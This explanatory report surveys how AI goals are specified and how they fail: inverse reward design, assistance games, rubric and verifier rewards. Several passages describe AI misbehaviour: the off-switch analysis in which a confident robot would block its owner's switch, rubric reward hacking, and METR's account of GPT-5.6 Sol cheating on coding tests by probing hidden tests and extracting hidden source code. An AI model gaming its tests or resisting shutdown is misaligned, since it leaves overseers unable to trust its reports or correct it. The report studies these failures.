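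Learning the planner also introduced error, because the program had to use a neural network that could only approximate planning. When the demonstrator was optimal, the inferred reward earned 98.1% of the maximum if the program used an exact model of the demonstrator, and 86.9% if it used a network that had learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, designers should combine learning with what psychologists know about particular biases.

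That knowledge must be used carefully. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on the human ratings used to train language models, criticises methods that treat every answer to a question likely to trigger a bias as unreliable, because they also discard the answers of people who avoided the bias.

Shah and colleagues' result is encouraging, but the demonstrators in their grids were trying to reach the squares with the highest rewards, and mostly succeeded. The assumption that people act close to optimally is reasonable for an experienced driver on a familiar road, but much less plausible for someone saving for a pension. A machine that assumed it might infer that people who save too little don't mind being poor when they are old.

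### Treating the written reward as evidence

People can usually say something about what they want, even if they can't specify it completely. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a machine should treat a written reward function as evidence about the designer's wishes instead of as a definition of them. They called this inverse reward design. Its main assumption is that designers choose a function because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind:

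P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in those situations)

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target and sets a reward of −1 for each square of path and −5 for each square of grass. On the map the designer has in mind, the robot can cross six squares of path or two of grass. It loses 6 points on the path and 10 on the grass, so it takes the path. Any value for grass below −3 would have produced the same route. The robot should therefore infer that grass is probably worse than −3, but it has no reason to treat −5 as exact.

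Now suppose the robot encounters lava, which the designer never considered. The written function gives lava the default value, 0. The robot can go around on eight squares of path, or take a short cut over two squares of path and two of lava. If the robot takes the function literally, the long way scores −8 and the short cut scores −2, so it drives into the lava.

The designer's map contained no lava, so the written function would have produced the same behaviour there whatever lava was really worth. The 0 it assigns to lava is therefore no evidence of lava's true value. Suppose the robot considers −20, 0 and +20 equally likely for each lava square. The average is still 0, so a robot that maximised its expected reward would still take the short cut despite this uncertainty.

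It also needs a cautious rule for choosing under uncertainty. In the worst case the shortcut scores −2 − 40 = −42, while the long way scores −8 for certain. A robot that compares worst cases therefore takes the long way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined inverse reward design with this kind of cautious planning.

The same reasoning applies to the crash penalties in driving research. A penalty of 10 may have made a car behave well in a particular simulator, but it is poor evidence of how bad the person who chose it thinks a real crash would be.

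But a cautious robot may also avoid a puddle or a new carpet if the designer didn't think of those either. The method depends on the robot detecting that lava is new. If its sensors classify lava as path, it will apply the value for path without caution.

### Playing on the same side

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches before it acts. In an assistance game, the person and the machine act together in the same environment and share one reward function, which only the person knows at the start. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces assistance games back to work by Fern and colleagues in 2014 and by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016.

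Let θ stand for whatever the person knows about the goal and the machine doesn't. At each step t the person takes an action aᴴ and the machine an action aᴿ, and together they try to maximise

J = E[ Σₜ γ^(t−1) × R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

where sₜ is the state of the world and γ is the discount. The machine has to choose its actions from the history alone, because it can't see θ. It therefore has a reason to watch the person, to ask questions and to accept corrections. It gains nothing by tricking the person into a good rating, because its reward depends on the real goal and not on the rating.

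This uncertainty can also give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of papers. Throwing them out is worth 10 to the owner if they are scrap and −20 if the owner needs them. The robot assigns a 70% probability to their being scrap. It can act at once, switch itself off or wait for the owner, who knows what the papers are and will switch it off if it is about to make a mistake.

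act at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

switch itself off: 0

wait for the owner: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is best because the owner lets the robot continue only when that is a good idea. More generally, if U is the unknown value of the action to the owner, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U] or 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this argument in 2017 with a model called the off-switch game.

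The result depends on the owner being reliable. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, regardless of the kind of papers, waiting is worth 7 × (1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e. This is better than acting at once only if e is below 6/13, or about 46%. That threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the papers are scrap | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for an owner who never errs | Owner's error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
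|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

### When does the machine stop deferring?

The table also shows the main objection to relying on uncertainty. The robot defers because its owner has information it lacks, so it has less reason to wait as it learns. Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the robot has learned everything it can from people, it will do whatever looks best on the evidence and has no further reason to let them stop it. This can happen while it still has doubts about the goal, if it expects that nothing people do will resolve those doubts.

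Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the papers are scrap and believes that its owner makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. The owner reaches for the switch. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the papers are scrap falls to

(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 84%

Throwing them out is still worth 0.84 × 10 − 0.16 × 20 = 5.2, so the robot would have a reason to block the switch if it could. It has taken the owner's objection into account and concluded that the owner is probably mistaken.

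People want an off switch mainly for the cases in which the machine is wrong, so it isn't enough for a defender of assistance games to reply that a machine that really knows what its owner wants helps the owner by ignoring a mistaken command. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Milli and colleagues (2017), who warn that a machine with a faulty model of people's rewards can make disastrous decisions with high confidence. Their own result makes this worse, because the robot can always attribute an owner's protests to bias instead of preference.

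Another reply is that the learning never finishes, because people's tastes change and new situations keep arising. That is probably true, but the robot can stop deferring long before it is certain. At 99% confidence, it would already have stopped waiting for an owner who was wrong one time in forty.

Designers could instead make the machine allow for the possibility that its whole model of people is wrong. If the robot initially assigned a 10% chance to having misunderstood what the papers were for, it would be only 90% confident and would tolerate an error rate of up to 18%. This seems the best of the replies, although someone has to choose the 10% and prevent the robot from reasoning away that doubt. Designers could also require the machine to obey the switch regardless of its beliefs. That may be sensible, but the machine would then defer because of a separate rule, not because it is uncertain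 about what people want.

### Helping someone build a house

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny environments with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in a version of the computer game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which holds one of ten types of block, including air. Only the person can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point, whoever makes it.

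PPO, a standard learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues point out that an assistant rewarded this way might try to stop the person from building so it could place the blocks itself.

The program AssistanceZero separates working out the plan from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The program then uses these predictions to search possible sequences of actions, much as AlphaZero does in chess.

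Training took far more games than people could play, so the researchers needed a simulated person. They recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared eight models with what those people did. Models that only maximised reward imitated people poorly. One completed 79% of the house in three minutes, whereas real people completed 25%. Pure imitation was too slow, with 41% complete after ten minutes compared with 80% for people. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which came close to people's progress, with 26% complete after three minutes and 75% after ten.

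They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learned by prediction, as language models do.

| Assistant, working with the simulated person | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the person will do | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

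The researchers then tested the assistants with real people. Each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then four times in random order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave the imitating assistant an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when someone removed one block from a wall that was too high, it removed the other extra blocks.

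This is good evidence that a machine can infer a hidden goal from a vast number of possibilities and be useful before it is sure. But the goal, though hidden, was well defined. Every house had an exact plan, and the researchers knew in advance that the score would be the number of blocks out of place. An architect's client has no such plan and may change their mind when they see the walls go up. The assistant also had no off switch, so the experiment didn't test whether its deference would last.

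### From objectives to weights

Designers can also get help writing the function. Knox, who led the review of driving rewards, co-authored two methods from 2026 that replace trial and error with structured questions.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) starts with a plain description of the task and asks why each objective matters. For a route planner, people might want to avoid traffic and roadworks because both add time to the trip, so the underlying objective is to minimise time. Similarly, the underlying objective of avoiding tolls and saving fuel is to minimise cost. The designer then chooses a measure for each objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds, its price in dollars, the sharpest acceleration or a passenger's satisfaction score.

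This usually gives more measurements than anyone wants to collect, so the designer then draws a graph of which ones cause which. A measurement is covered if the designer includes it or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose satisfaction, measured by a survey, depends only on trip length and braking sharpness. If the survey takes 10 units of effort and the other two measurements take 1 and 2, using those two instead of the survey saves 7. Shi and Knox give an efficient algorithm that finds the complete set requiring the least effort in any such graph.

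Replacing a result with its causes works only if the graph is right. If passengers also dislike the car's loud announcements, a function based on time and braking will miss this, but a survey might catch it. The replacement also risks rewarding a method instead of an outcome, as lane-keeping rewards do.

The last step is to choose the weights. Shi and Knox assume that the reward is a weighted sum, and ask people to compare invented outcomes. Suppose a passenger values a minute at somewhere between $0 and $2. If they wouldn't pay $10 to save ten minutes, a minute is worth less than $1 to them. If they would pay $5, it is worth between 50 cents and $1. Each answer halves the range, so eight questions narrow it to less than a cent.

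With several weights, the possible combinations form a region in a space of n dimensions, and each question cuts off part of it. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where κ rises with the number of weights, the size of the initial region and the precision required. The method therefore needs very few questions, but it assumes consistent answers. If a passenger mistakenly refused to pay $5, that answer would rule out every value above 50 cents, and no later question would test those values again. The paper presents no experiments, so it doesn't show how often people make such mistakes or whether the resulting functions produce good behaviour.

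### Asking about imagined results

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests a related method called EARS. It is meant for tasks where trying things out is slow or dangerous. For example, asking people which of several bad lockdowns they disliked least would require imposing all of them first.

Two copies of Google's Gemini 3 language model hold a structured conversation, one playing a person affected by the decision and the other a facilitator. They agree on a few measurable features, such as the share of the population in a critical condition and the strictness of the rules, and write code to calculate each one. The method then generates outcomes by choosing random totals for these features, and presents them in pairs for a choice of the better one. It selects pairs on which the reward functions still under consideration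 differ most. The outcomes in each pair differ in at most two features, to make them easier to compare. The method uses the choices to calculate a weight for each feature.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used simulators for pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two known reward functions for each. They measured success by how similarly the learned and true rewards ranked 500 simulated runs. A score of 1 means the rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. At a score of 0.85, the learned and true rewards rank about 92% of pairs of runs the same way, and at 0.27, about 63%.

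In the most practical version, a language model answered the questions after reading a written description of the objectives. The alternative was to have a language model write the reward function directly from the same description. Of the two descriptions used, one resembled what a careful person might write, and the other was based on the true function's code and stated the trade-offs in detail.

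| True objective | Direct, realistic description | EARS, realistic description | Direct, detailed description | EARS, detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: few critical cases, with light and stable rules | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: minimise health risks | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: minimise cost and the risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: maximise average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

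EARS did much better on the first insulin objective and slightly better on most of the others. A more detailed description didn't reliably help the model that wrote the function directly, which suggests that comparing outcomes can be a better way to set weights than describing them.

The two remaining objectives were harder. One added a political penalty for tightening the rules when infections were low, and the other balanced speed in traffic against safe distances. Even with the detailed description, EARS scored only 0.32 and 0.20 on them. With the realistic description of the traffic objective, it did worse than direct prompting.

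Better answers seem to help. When the true reward function generated 2,000 slightly noisy answers, the score on the harder pandemic objective was 0.73. In these tests EARS also needed no more answers than methods that learned from real simulator runs. But those scores are probably too favourable. The true functions can't score an invented list of totals, so the researchers fitted a substitute that could, using the same 500 runs they used to measure success.

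The true functions also contain judgements that people might dispute. Both pandemic functions assign the same penalty to having 1% of the population critically ill as to the strictest level of restrictions. Both insulin functions subtract ten trillion points if the patient dies. A high score means that EARS recovered these trade-offs, but it doesn't measure whether the people affected would accept them.

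No people answered questions in any of these experiments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is still unknown whether people can sensibly compare imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible. A doctor might find it easy to choose between two real patients' charts, but hard to say whether a month of perfect blood sugar with no insulin would be better than a month that could happen.

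## How are general AI systems given goals today, and how do those goals fail?

People ask the same language model for limericks, diagnoses and computer programs, so developers can't have human judges compare every kind of result in advance. Instead, developers train the model in stages and optimise a different objective in each.

| Method | Number that training maximises | Who or what supplies it |
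|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Log-probability of the next piece of text | The people who wrote the text |
| Preference model | A prediction of which answer a rater would choose | Raters, human or AI, through their comparisons |
| Written principles | A score for following the principles, or the log-probability of examples that follow them | The company writes the principles, and people or models apply them |
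| Verifier | Usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail | A known answer or a set of tests |
| Rubric | The weighted share of criteria that an answer meets | People or models write the criteria, and another model marks the answer |

### Imitation and preferences

Training begins with ordinary text. The model goes through it one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write the objective for one text as

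Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token that actually comes next. With natural logarithms, a model that gives this token a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69, and one that gives it 0.9 scores −0.11. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its two V4 models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents, according to its own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

Developers can use so much text because nobody has to judge whether it is good. For the same reason, the model learns to predict mistakes as well as facts. If one writer in ten misspells a word, the best prediction gives the misspelling a probability of 10%. Developers then train the model with the same formula on instructions paired with good responses, counting only the tokens of the response. The people who write or select these responses decide what the model imitates at this stage.

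Reinforcement learning comes next, and scores answers that the model writes itself. Yang and colleagues describe each action as the next token, the state as the request plus everything the model has written so far, and the reward as usually arriving once, at the end. The hard part is finding a score. The parcel robot's difficulty doesn't arise within a single answer, because the state contains the whole history.

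OpenAI's InstructGPT made one solution standard in 2022. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the preference model, then learns a score r for each answer, such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the method Mazeika and colleagues used to fit utilities to language models. If raters choose A over B three times out of four, A should score ln 3, or about 1.1, more than B. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. The raters are sometimes other AI systems, and Yang and colleagues mention a case where the rater was an earlier version of the same model.

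A preference model predicts which answer raters will choose when they read several, and that may not be the answer that helps the person who asked. For example, a rater comparing two pieces of tax advice doesn't find out which one the tax office would have accepted.

Companies also write down how they want a model to behave. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used a fixed list of principles to guide training. The system card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini describes training the models to reason about the company's safety policies when a request might be unsafe. A written policy is much closer to how people give each other instructions, and it can include reasons and exceptions. But training still needs a numerical objective, so someone has to select examples that follow the policy, or a judge has to score how well each answer follows it.

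### When a machine can check the answer

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the judge with a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the model's code on a set of tests. These tasks resemble chess because they have the first item on Simon's list, a definite test that a machine can apply. A verifier also needs so little computation that developers can use it to mark millions of attempts, and flattery in an answer doesn't affect the mark.

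A check may still cover less than the task requires. Unlike the rules of chess, which define winning, a set of tests only samples what a program should do. If three tests check whether a program sorts lists correctly, a program that stores the three expected results passes them all but can't sort anything else. Even in mathematics, a model can reach the right number by a faulty argument.

Most requests have no such test. For these, DeepSeek used to train a preference model on human comparisons, but dropped this method for V4. It now uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria, and a language model that reasons about an answer before scoring it. DeepSeek trains the same network to write answers and to judge them. In its report, DeepSeek claims that this makes the scores very robust and requires few human judgements. The risk is that the network will miss its own mistakes, since if it has learned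 something false, it may both state it and mark it correct.

DeepSeek trains separate specialists in this way, with different rewards for different fields, and then trains the final model to match them, so no single reward function covers everything the final model learned. OpenAI also uses language models as graders. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, they read transcripts and give scores that help determine the reward.

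### Turning a vague request into a rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual kind of rubric, in which each criterion has a weight and a judge decides only whether the answer meets it. Suppose a question about chest pain has three criteria: tell the person to call an ambulance (weight 5), list other warning signs (3), and recommend a prescription drug (−2, because this is a fault). An answer that mentions the ambulance but does neither of the other two things scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7, because avoiding the fault earns 2 points.

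In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate version by training a language model to write small interactive web applications, such as a budget planner or a quiz. A one-line request leaves a lot open, so another model first expands it, filling the most important gaps with simple defaults that a judge can check. That model then divides the expanded request into requirements that can each fail separately. The model in training receives the expanded request, so it doesn't have to do all the structuring that Simon's architect did for himself.

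The reward has three levels:

- 0 if the application has the wrong format or its code contains errors
- 0.1 if the code is valid but the application fails when it runs
- 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P) if it runs, where P is the total penalty for requirements it doesn't meet, capped just below 1

An application that runs and has penalties of 0.25 therefore scores 0.8. For each request, the model writes several applications, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If four applications score 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the average is 0.375, and the model learns to write more applications like the first two. If none of the four was perfect, an all-or-nothing reward would give them all a 0, and the model would learn nothing from them.

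The judge also identifies the code that probably caused each fault. If an application scores below average, training gives this code three times as much weight as the rest. If it scores above average, the code without faults gets slightly more weight. The researchers used MiniAppBench, a test of web applications, to compare several versions of the training.

| Training | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
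| Original model | 9.05% |
| Imitation of examples | 26.85% |
| Imitation, then an all-or-nothing reward | 27.00% |
| Imitation, then the graded reward | 33.00% |
| Graded reward, with faulty code penalised even in above-average applications | 37.00% |
| Graded reward, with the weighting described above | 41.25% |

A model that wrote a perfect application every time would get the top score under both the all-or-nothing reward and the graded one, yet the model learned almost nothing from one of them. More than half of the improvement over imitation came from showing the model where its faults were, which the reward alone doesn't do. The best signal for learning can therefore differ from the goal, as it did for the simulated animal that did better with a penalty for thirst.

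The gains partly carried over to a second test, ArtifactsBench, where the score rose from 71.71 to 76.19. But the pass rate for tools, one of MiniAppBench's six categories, fell from 31.58% to 24.14%. The training judge also predicts an application's behavior from its code rather than clicking its buttons, so it can reward an application that looks correct but doesn't work.

### Language models that write reward functions

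A developer can also use a language model to write the reward function as code, then train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on it. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues did this for a realistic racing game in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025). Sony already had GT Sophy, a superhuman AI driver for the game, trained with a reward function that experts had refined over a long time. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a list of the game's variables and one instruction, to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

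In each round, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, and a filter chose five of them for training. A second model, GPT-4.1, compared the five resulting drivers in pairs, using video and driving data, to find the best one. One researcher then described that driver's faults, and GPT-4o used the comments to write the next ten functions. After four rounds, the researchers trained a final driver for longer. They repeated the process ten times.

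To evaluate the drivers, the researchers had to quantify sportsmanship after all. They measured how long each car spent touching other cars. They also measured how long it spent off the track, because some drivers had gained an advantage from illegal shortcuts. The limits on both times came from the worst results of five GT Sophy drivers. Each test was a four-lap race from last place against 19 cars controlled by the game.

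| Method | Final drivers within the limits | Final drivers with a better average place than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten functions per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One function per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten functions per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A few words from a person in each round raised the number of acceptable drivers from three to ten. The original instruction was enough to produce fast cars, but the comments seem to have supplied much of what the researchers meant by sportsmanship. GPT-4.1 judged which driver was better reasonably well. It agreed with human experts 74% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time. Its agreement with them was only 63% when it had only video.

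The generated functions mostly contained the same terms. When the researchers adjusted the weights, the functions correlated almost perfectly with one of the best. This suggests that GPT-4o was good at listing what matters in a race but less reliable at deciding how much each thing matters. Knox and colleagues found the same fault in most driving rewards. The experiment used only one car and one track, so the weights might need adjusting again for others.

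### What happens when the reward leaves something out

The researchers could add time off the track to the reward because they had seen cars take shortcuts. An example shows what can happen when an omission from the reward goes uncorrected. Suppose a pupil has ten hours a week for spelling (s) and maths (m), so that s + m = 10. The parents' true utility is ln s + ln m, which means that each extra hour of a subject helps less than the one before. The parents hire a tutor but pay only for spelling.

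| Hours of spelling (the reward) | Hours of maths | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first the reward works well, because the pupil was neglecting spelling. Beyond five hours, the loss in maths outweighs each further gain in spelling. Going from 9 hours to 9.99 raises the reward by 11% but lowers the true utility by 4.5, far more than the parents gained at the start.

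Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. People care about L attributes of the world, but the reward mentions fewer than L of them. The theorem assumes that:

1. People's utility is continuous and increases with every attribute, and the reward is continuous and increases with every attribute it mentions.
2. The attributes compete for limited resources. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and increases with every attribute.
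3. For every level of utility u, the possible states with a utility of at least u form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad.
4. The agent eventually pushes its reward as high as it can go.
5. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough before it reaches its minimum.

Under these conditions, optimising the reward eventually brings utility down to any level u, however low, provided that the minimum in the fifth condition is low enough for that u. If the reward settles at its highest value, utility stays at or below u. The third condition is also necessary, because without it the agent can maximise some incomplete reward without this guaranteed loss. The pupil's case fits the theorem if we measure each subject by the logarithm of its hours, which can fall without limit.

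Either of two changes to the example would break one of the conditions. If the parents' utility were s + m, an hour of one subject would fully replace an hour of the other, and the total would be 10 however the tutor divided the time, which breaks the third condition. If the school instead insisted on four hours of maths, the worst the tutor could do by maximising spelling would be ln 6 + ln 4 = 3.18. That is still better than the 2.77 at the start, so the minimum is too high to meet the fifth condition.

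The second condition is the easiest to doubt. Some omitted attributes don't compete with the ones in the reward. For example, gentle braking makes a car's ride smoother and also saves fuel. They start to compete once the agent can no longer improve the rewarded attributes without worsening the omitted ones, so the theorem applies to strong optimisation and doesn't predict when the harm begins. Developers also avoid maximising the reward completely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual objective, which includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

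The attributes left out of a reward also tend to be the ones that are hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends videos or articles. Advertising revenue is easy to measure, the quality of engagement and the diversity of content are harder, and the wellbeing of the community is extremely hard. In their model, utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. An even division gives 5 of each, for a utility of 20. A reward that counts only revenue and quality leads to about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1.

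They suggest changing the reward as circumstances change. An extra hour of spelling is worth about 1/s and an extra hour of maths 1/m, so the parents should pay for spelling until the pupil reaches five hours and then stop. They prove that repeated corrections improve the outcome if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. But people must be able to see all the attributes, including those they left out of the reward, and the agent must let them change the reward. The second requirement may fail, as it did when the robot stopped deferring to its owner.

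### Reward hacking with rubrics

Developers had seen this pattern before they used rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues that optimised a language model to score well on one preference model, while a second, "gold" preference model stood in for the truth. Beyond a certain point, further optimisation lowered the score the language model received from the gold model.

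*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* writes a judge's score as

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The judge's bias might favour long answers, flattery or assurances that the answer is correct. If the bias adds 2 points to a padded answer with a quality of 6, the judge scores it 8, above a plain answer with a quality of 7, and training reinforces the padded answer. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias instead of the quality.

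Mahmoud and colleagues measured this directly. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions, with one judge marking its answers against rubrics. Three stronger models marked the same answers using the same rubrics, but their marks did not affect training. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated the weighted share that all three stronger models marked as unmet.

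With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of wrongly accepted criteria rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. In the most common kind of error, the judge accepted an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. On a separate medical test, the model trained by this judge improved until step 200 but had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training judge's scores kept rising, so they did not reveal the decline. With a stronger judge, the share of wrongly accepted criteria stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

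The rubrics were also a problem, and a better judge didn't solve it. The researchers showed the three strong models pairs of medical answers, one from before training with the stronger judge and one from after. The strong models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without it.

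| Quality, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and 9% was on correctness or things it should avoid. Listing the facts a good answer includes is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can be misleading or too long. Training raised the share of content criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the criteria for correctness and things to avoid fell slightly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this rubric exploitation, because the answers score well while violating the spirit of the criteria.

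Completeness here corresponds to the hours of spelling, and conciseness to the hours of maths. The experiment doesn't prove that the unbalanced weights caused the decline, because the researchers didn't train another model with balanced weights. They also trained only once in each setting, and the overall quality was judged by models, not patients or doctors. But the same three models gave opposite verdicts with and without the rubric, so the reversal can't be due to a difference between judges.

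*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to learn the weaknesses of particular criteria. This raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on one test and 7% on another, and worked best when 30 to 50% of the criteria were left out. It can't make answers concise if no criterion covers conciseness, so *RubricArmor* proposes repairing the rubrics before training begins.

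### Cheating on tests with definite answers

Verifiers don't prevent this behaviour even in programming. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

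METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

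| How METR counts detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, but the estimate changes by a factor of more than twenty depending on what counts as success, even though every task is in software, where success should be relatively easy to define. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It bases its view that the model's abilities aren't far beyond those of competing models partly on other test results from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

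These results don't show how the model came to cheat, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often it happens. But training with a verifier could encourage it. Suppose a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, while a cheating attempt passes 90% of the time if undetected and scores 0 if detected. If the developer detects a share d of the cheating, a cheating attempt scores 0.9 × (1 − d) on average, so an honest attempt scores higher on average only if d is above two-thirds. If honest attempts passed only 3% of the time, as they might on a harder task, d would have to be above about 97%.

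Scoring detected cheating at −1 instead of 0 would reduce the second figure to 46%. The developer would then have to choose the size of the penalty, as with a car crash, and a judge that mistook unusual honest solutions for cheating would discourage those too. A penalty also rewards cheating that the judge can't detect. METR therefore takes some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It would worry more about a later model that appeared to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

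## Should a general AI have a single utility function at all?

Every training method in use today maximises a number, and models have found ways to score well without doing what people wanted. Developers could keep improving how that number is defined, but some researchers would prefer a general AI system that doesn't maximise a single function.

### The case for one function

Defenders of a single function point out that every choice between competing goods makes a trade-off, whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose a transport authority spends £2 million on a junction that will save one life, and in the same year refuses to spend £500,000 on a barrier that would also save one. The first decision makes sense only if a life is worth at least £2 million, and the second only if it is worth no more than £500,000. If four such barriers were available, the authority could have spent the £2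 million on them and saved four people instead of one. If it had written down a value for a life, it would have had to change one of the decisions, and the public could have objected to the figure. The money-pump arguments are similar but concern circular preferences.

When a system serves many people, the argument usually relies on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which criticises this use of it, sets out the assumptions. The system and all the people satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they agree about the probabilities, and the system prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

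U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Suppose a program is designed to be fair to Anna and Ben, so its utility is the lower of their two utilities. Plan A gives them 1 and 0, plan B gives them 0 and 1, and plan C gives them 0.4 each. The program scores A and B at 0 and C at 0.4, so it prefers C to a coin toss between A and B. But the toss gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, so they would both rather have the toss. A program that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with positive weights, never chooses an option when both of them prefer another available one.

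Harsanyi argued for equal weights because a decision-maker who didn't know which person they would turn out to be should give each the same probability. But the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so equal weights are meaningless until someone decides how to compare one person's gains with another's, and the theorem provides no way to do that.

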